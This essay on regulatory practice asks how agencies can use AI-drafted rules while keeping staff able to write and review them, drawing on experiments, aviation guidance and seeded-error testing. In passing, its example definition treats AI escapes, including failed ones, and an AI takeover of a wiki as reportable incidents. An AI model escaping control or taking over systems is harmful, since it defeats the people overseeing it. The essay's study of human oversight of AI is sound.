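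The second row covers only the main criteria. Officials can't write every criterion in a large test, but they can decide what a good answer must do before a model fills in the details. The third row covers only the reasons for a rule. A model can draft other parts of the preamble, such as the history of earlier rules or the description of the statute. Dooling would reserve the whole preamble and the supporting analysis for the agency's staff. That would be safer if officials can't separate the reasons from the background, but it would take time they could spend on the reasons.

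Aida expects AI to become better than people at some complex predictions, such as which drugs are too risky to allow, and thinks people need not always be at the core of rulemaking. An agency could then test the model against benchmarks instead of relying on written comments and replies. The criteria above would allow a model to predict how many patients a drug will harm. But someone still has to set the standard for how much harm is acceptable for a given benefit, and write the benchmark that shows whether the predictions are good enough. The standard and the benchmark become more important as AI does more of the analysis.

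Careful rulemaking takes a lot of staff time, and an understaffed regulator may object that it doesn't have enough. Silver recalls that seven attorneys and economists worked nearly full-time for over a year on one rule about how lenders pay loan officers, whereas DOGE assumed that revoking a section of regulation takes a total of 36 hours without AI. But definitions and core reasons are usually a small part of the text, so a regulator can reserve those for its staff and still use AI for most of the pages.

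### If every detail can carry policy

The most serious objection is that policy can't be cleanly separated from detail. Suppose the official writes a good definition that includes failed escapes, and a model designs a reporting form that requires the date the harm occurred. A company that wants to report a failed escape has no date to enter, so it gives up. The form has narrowed the definition, even though everyone thought of it as paperwork.

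Aida similarly warns that tedious, detailed work can still be intellectually meaningful. In *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government ‘for the People’?*, Goodwin and Salem (2026) argue that as AI takes on more decisions, policy will increasingly depend on how agencies buy and configure it. The public can comment on a proposed rule but usually not on a purchase. They point to the dispute between the US Defense Department and Anthropic over using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In their view, the company's refusal stopped the department, when laws or oversight should have settled the question.

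The objection shows that an agency can't declare a whole type of work, such as designing forms, safe to delegate, but not that all details matter equally. OFPP faced the same difficulty with contractors and advised agencies to divide each function into activities and assess them separately. An agency could do this with AI drafts by asking whether a detail might change who has to act, what they must do, when they must do it or what happens if they don't. The form's typeface almost certainly wouldn't change any of these, but the required date of harm would change who can report, so the official should decide on it herself.

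The agency should ask the same question about prompts and software settings. If someone instructs a model to pass on only incident reports that mention harm, that instruction in effect defines "serious", even if it never appears in a published rule. It meets the same criteria as the definition in the first row of the table, so an official should write it.

An agency will still miss some details. Noticing that a date box changes the definition requires imagining an incident in which no harm occurred, and someone who has never written a definition may not think of one. The agency should therefore decide what to delegate while it still has people who have written definitions, and have them review some of the work that everyone else considers mechanical.

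## How can an institution keep its competence while using AI drafts?

Once an agency has decided which first drafts its people will write, it has to make sure they can still write them and can check the drafts AI writes. Most proposed remedies give people back some of the work that AI took over. Several have experimental support, but each experiment lasted one session and tested only whether people reviewed better that day. Whether they would keep the skill for ten years was not tested.

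### Writing a page before opening the draft

The simplest remedy is for the official to write down the question, her criteria and a one-page position before she reads any model output. Her page on "serious AI incident" might say that the regulator wants to hear about failed escapes and that she leans towards the conduct wording. If the model's draft then covers only harm, she is more likely to notice because it conflicts with what she has already written.

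The best evidence for this comes from *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026), in which 393 people acted as city councillors deciding whether to drop lawsuits against a company in exchange for its help with water contamination it had caused. Participants read seven documents, some of them unreliable, and wrote an essay defending their decision. Essays gained points for valid arguments, references to the documents and judgments about their trustworthiness, and lost points for fabrications, repetition and writing errors. The researchers varied the time limit and when participants could use a chatbot.

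| When people had the chatbot | Average score with 10 minutes | Average score with 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third of the time | 3.8 | 4.5 |
| Throughout | 3.5 | 4.7 |
| Last third | 1.9 | 5.8 |
| Never | 2.8 | 5.8 |

With 30 minutes, people who started without the chatbot scored about a point higher than those who had it from the beginning. The gaps between individual groups at 30 minutes could be due to chance, but the reversal between the two time limits is statistically strong. People who never had the chatbot also remembered more of the documents than those who had it throughout. People who got the chatbot late made about as many arguments as those who worked alone, but their essays were less one-sided. Some had argued only against the company's offer, then used the last ten minutes to add points in its favour.

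This suggests that an official should think first and then ask the model what she has missed. Thinking first takes time, and the agency has to allow for it. When participants had only ten minutes, those who got the chatbot late did worst, so an office that tells staff to think first but keeps its old deadlines may get worse work than if it had let them use AI from the start. The experiment also gave participants all the relevant documents, whereas an official has to find them herself.

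### Making people think before they accept advice

Writing first is an example of cognitive forcing, psychologists' term for adding a step that makes people think before they can accept an answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports an early test with AI advice. The researchers showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to request it, wait 30 seconds for it or give their own answer first.

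When the AI was wrong and people saw its suggestion immediately, only 8% of their answers named the right ingredient. A forcing step raised this to 27%, still well below the 49% for people without any AI. It also reduced how often people followed the wrong advice, from 64% to 48%. Across all the meals, forcing made almost no difference to accuracy, presumably because people also rejected some good advice.

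Participants found the forcing designs more complex but, on average, didn't like them significantly less. People who said they liked or trusted their system tended to do worse when it was wrong, so an agency that chooses its review software by staff preference could easily pick the version that lets the most errors through.

Newer results are mixed. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) asked 214 people to review AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. One group identified the plan's hidden assumptions, another considered what would happen if an important step changed, a third did both exercises and a fourth did neither. The assumptions group missed the fewest errors, but it was clearly better only than the what-if group. When the researchers adjusted for differences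 between people and tasks, the assumptions group was less accurate than the group that did no exercise. Participants found doing both exercises the most helpful, although this had no clear effect on how many errors they missed.

*AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper about manipulative chatbots, cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing methods failed to reduce the bias that AI advice introduced into judgments of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. In medicine, training people to use such methods themselves has had mixed results. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes one randomised trial in which training in cognitive errors and how to counter them improved diagnosis, and another study in which training in forcing strategies didn't reduce medical students' errors. Because a checklist that looks sensible may have no effect, an agency should test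 any added step on its own reviewers.

### Letting AI criticise instead of write

An agency can also have an official write the draft and a model look for faults in it. This keeps her in practice at drafting and gives her criticism that isn't limited by a reviewer's time. But she may accept bad criticism and make a good draft worse.

In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) tested whether having to give reasons affects which AI suggestions people accept. The 129 participants were students who had each written a short proposal for analysing data. A model gave every student eight suggestions, four of them deliberately bad. One, for example, cited an invented or misapplied theory with fictitious references, and another recommended irrelevant data. Some students only accepted or rejected each suggestion, while others also had to write a reason. Students who had to give reasons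 accepted 41% of the bad suggestions, compared with 65% for the rest. Both groups accepted about the same number of good suggestions.

Students who didn't accept everything typically took five minutes when they had to give reasons and two when they didn't. That is little extra time for such a large improvement. But many of the reasons were thin, such as "worth adding", and some students pasted in the same phrase for every bad suggestion. A real critic would probably make fewer bad suggestions than this one, so people might check it less carefully.

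The model should flag problems and leave the official to fix them. In Shen and Tamkin's programming experiment, people who had a chatbot repeatedly find and fix their errors learned the least. If a model flags that an official's definition misses failed escapes, she gets much more practice by writing the new clause herself than by having the model supply it.

### Practising without AI, as pilots do

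An agency could have its staff write a fixed share of texts without AI, perhaps one definition in five. Firms do something similar when they outsource only part of a task. Aviation has the longest experience with protecting a skill that automation has mostly replaced, and the results have been discouraging.

In January 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a safety alert, *Manual Flight Operations* (2013), that encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. AVweb's *FAA Urges Maintenance Of Manual Flight Skills* reports that flight data had shown an increase in errors when pilots flew by hand. The US Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) found that the FAA didn't know whether airlines had followed this advice and had no way to measure how often pilots flew by hand. The FAA estimated that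 pilots used automation for 90% of flight time. PBS reports that two of the nine airlines the auditors visited actively discouraged flying by hand under normal conditions.

The FAA's *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017) gave more detailed advice. It recommended that airlines permit and encourage pilots to fly by hand when conditions allow, occasionally for whole departures and arrivals, and test manual flying in training. In 2020, the FAA proposed a survey to find out how airlines had responded (*Agency Information Collection Activities*). The industry was still discussing the problem after European regulators updated their guidance in June 2025, according to Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis*.

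None of this shows that the guidance failed, because pilots' skills might have declined further without it. But after more than seven years of encouraging manual flying, the FAA still had to ask airlines what they had done. An agency that merely encourages staff to draft without AI could also end up not knowing whether they do.

Requiring staff to write a fixed share of definitions without AI would be easier to check, since anyone can count them. The FAA advises against quotas for manual flying unless scientific evidence supports them, and wants captains to consider the weather, traffic and their crew's experience. This objection is weaker in policy work, where an official can write a definition without AI and still ask a model to look for mistakes before publishing it. But no evidence yet supports a particular share. Staff could also meet the quota with easy texts, so the agency should choose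 the texts at random or deliberately choose difficult ones.

To keep people from losing their skills, *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) suggests that software that assigns work should occasionally give people tasks it would otherwise have given to AI, deliberately accepting a slight loss of efficiency. The paper, by Google DeepMind researchers, is mainly about how AI agents should delegate tasks to one another and to people. The researchers haven't tested whether their suggestion preserves anyone's skills.

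### Juniors who draft and reviewers who explain

Tomašev and colleagues propose that the same software track what junior staff can do and give them tasks slightly beyond their current ability. AI might provide a template at first and then gradually give less help. A new official could begin by completing an outline for a reporting rule and, a year later, write a whole rule without AI help.

LSE's *Banking AI Gains Without Hollowing Workforce Capabilities*, by students who discussed the issue with a few Bank of England staff, also recommends that juniors do the work themselves and that staff compare their own versions with AI-assisted ones. The comparison could partly replace a busy supervisor's comments. But a junior may assume that the more polished version is better, so she still needs somebody to tell her when hers was right. If she takes ten hours to write a definition and her supervisor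 spends two hours correcting it, the agency has spent twelve hours on a text that a model could draft in a minute. The main benefit is that she becomes a better official, but no known study has measured how much better.

The agency could also have its reviewer defend an AI draft aloud before it goes out. A colleague might ask which definition she rejected, whether the takeover of the German wiki would count, and why companies get fifteen days to report. She can't answer with a pasted comment like "worth adding", and getting a model to answer for her is harder than it would be in writing. Ten minutes of questions might be enough for most texts.

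No known experiment has tested oral defences of AI drafts. The closest evidence is the written reasons in the study by Tao and colleagues. An interview could improve on written reasons because the colleague can ask follow-up questions, but it could also reward confident speakers. If neither person thinks of near misses, the reviewer can defend the definition well without either noticing the gap. Tomašev and colleagues suggest a "pre-mortem", in which the reviewer describes how the decision might fail. This at least directs her attention to what the draft leaves out.

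### Keeping the drafts and limiting their number

An agency can't learn from its reviewers' corrections if it keeps only the final text. Hopkins, who has worked in British policing and investigations, argues in *When AI writes the first draft, public bodies still own the record* that public bodies should keep the AI's original draft and a history of who changed what. Hopkins also wants them to log serious corrections as near misses. Without that record, a tool may look reliable only because careful staff keep fixing its mistakes.

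This is a practitioner's opinion, but the reasoning is sound. The agency should also keep the prompts, because they show how much of the thinking the official did. The files take up little space, but someone has to study them, and staff may ask fewer naive questions if they know a court could later read their prompts. Correction counts are also ambiguous. If reviewers corrected 40 serious flaws last year and 20 this year, the drafts may have improved or the reviewers may have become worse at finding flaws.

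An office can also follow Ascher's advice and produce no more AI text than its staff can properly review. If staff have 30 hours a week for review and each draft takes two hours, the limit is 15 drafts a week. This is similar to a manager's "span of control", the number of people one manager can effectively supervise. Tomašev and colleagues think organisations need to establish how many AI agents an expert can oversee without too much fatigue or error. *I'm Not Reading All of That* (2026) describes software engineers who reviewed an AI agent's work and mostly considered what would happen if everything went as planned. That study wasn't about policy, but an official who checks only whether a rule works in ordinary cases would similarly miss problems that arise in other cases.

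A cap means fewer policies or longer waits, so an agency may want to vary the depth of review. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people who get too many approval requests start to approve them automatically. They suggest requiring reasons only when a task is important or uncertain, and letting routine work through with few extra steps.

### Testing reviewers with planted flaws

A seeded-error test can help show whether reviewers have become worse. The agency plants known flaws in practice drafts and counts how many the reviewers catch. It repeats the test a year or two later with different flaws of similar difficulty. The flaws should include omissions, such as a definition without near misses, as well as wrong dates and contradictions.

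Some drafts should contain no planted flaw, because otherwise a reviewer who objects to everything would get a perfect score. The agency also has to check its test materials. When Tao and colleagues examined 152 of their AI-written suggestions, five didn't fit the intended design, including one meant to be good that criticised a problem the student's draft didn't have. Reviewers should do part of the test without AI, to measure competence, and part with their usual tools, which comes closer to measuring oversight capacity.

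Suppose reviewers catch 24 of 30 flaws in the first test and 18 of 30 in the second. Their catch rate has dropped from 80% to 60%, which sounds alarming, but they might simply have had a bad day. A standard way to check is to divide the drop by the amount of variation that chance would produce:

z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two catch rates, p is the rate for both tests combined, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of flaws in each test. This gives z = 0.2 ÷ √(0.7 × 0.3 × 2/30), or about 1.7. Researchers usually want at least 1.96 before they treat a difference as more than chance.

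| | 30 flaws in each test | 100 flaws in each test |
|---|---|---|
| Caught in the first test | 24 | 80 |
| Caught in the second test | 18 | 60 |
| z | 1.7 | 3.1 |
| How often chance alone would produce a difference this large | About 9% of the time | About 0.2% of the time |
| Plausible size of the real change | Between a 3-point rise and a 43-point fall | A fall of 8 to 32 points |

The same drop is therefore weak evidence if staff are tested on 30 flaws and strong evidence if they are tested on 100. Even the larger test can't show that AI drafting caused the decline unless similar staff who still write their own drafts also take the test.

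### What a small office can learn

An office with four reviewers could plant 100 flaws by putting five in each of 20 drafts. If each draft takes two hours to review, each reviewer would spend ten hours, plus the time needed to prepare these drafts and some without flaws. The office could manage this every year or two. But a tired reviewer may miss several flaws in the same draft, so the 100 flaws provide less information than they would in 100 separate drafts.

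A test with only 30 flaws would often give the office false reassurance. Even if its reviewers' true catch rate had fallen from 80% to 60%, the test would fail to show a statistically significant drop about six times in ten. It would be even less useful for judging individuals, because a reviewer who catches six of eight flaws one year and four of eight the next may be just as good as before.

The office could combine the results of three years of 30-flaw tests and compare them with the next three years' results. A fall from 72 of 90 flaws found to 54 of 90 gives a z of about 2.9, but the comparison takes six years, and if a tenth of the staff leave each year, nearly half of the original reviewers will have gone by then. The result would show that the institution had become worse at finding flaws, but not whether the cause was deskilling or missed learning.

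Several regulators could instead share a set of practice drafts and combine their results. They would find out sooner whether reviewers in general were declining, though the average could hide a decline at one office. Even without proof of a decline, an office can treat a fall from 24 to 18 as a good reason to run another test and have reviewers write a few definitions without AI, since little effort is wasted if the alarm turns out to be false.

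### Why an institution might not bother

Suppose an office of ten people spends 5% of its time on practice and tests. That takes up half a person's work every year, and the director will have to explain why the office publishes fewer policies. If the lack of practice would cause a serious failure only after eight years, a director who stays for three will answer for the lower output, while a successor will benefit from avoiding the failure.

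Staff may not notice that they need practice, so they may not ask for it. In the study by Zhi and colleagues, people's essay scores varied with when they had the chatbot, but their ratings of their own critical thinking hardly did. The LSE students found that public bodies often list the skills their staff should have, but few appear to monitor whether those skills are declining.

Competition makes this worse for AI companies. If one company's staff take a month to write its safety criteria and a rival uses a model to write them in an afternoon, the rival may release its product first. Tomašev and colleagues expect AI agents in competitive markets to skip expensive safety checks for the same reason, and call for mandatory minimum checks. A regulator has no direct competitor, but the companies it oversees keep releasing new models, and ministers may not want to wait while officials practise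 drafting.

A legislature could require every agency or company to set aside some time for practice and to test its reviewers, so that none falls behind the others by doing so. The requirement would need a measurable result. Experts on flight monitoring wanted airlines to set clear standards because they believed pilots concentrate on the skills examiners test. But FAA inspectors told the auditors that they didn't know how to assess whether a pilot was monitoring the aircraft, apart from listening to what the crew said aloud. An inspector who saw only a regulator's signed approvals on AI drafts would know even less about how well anyone had read them.
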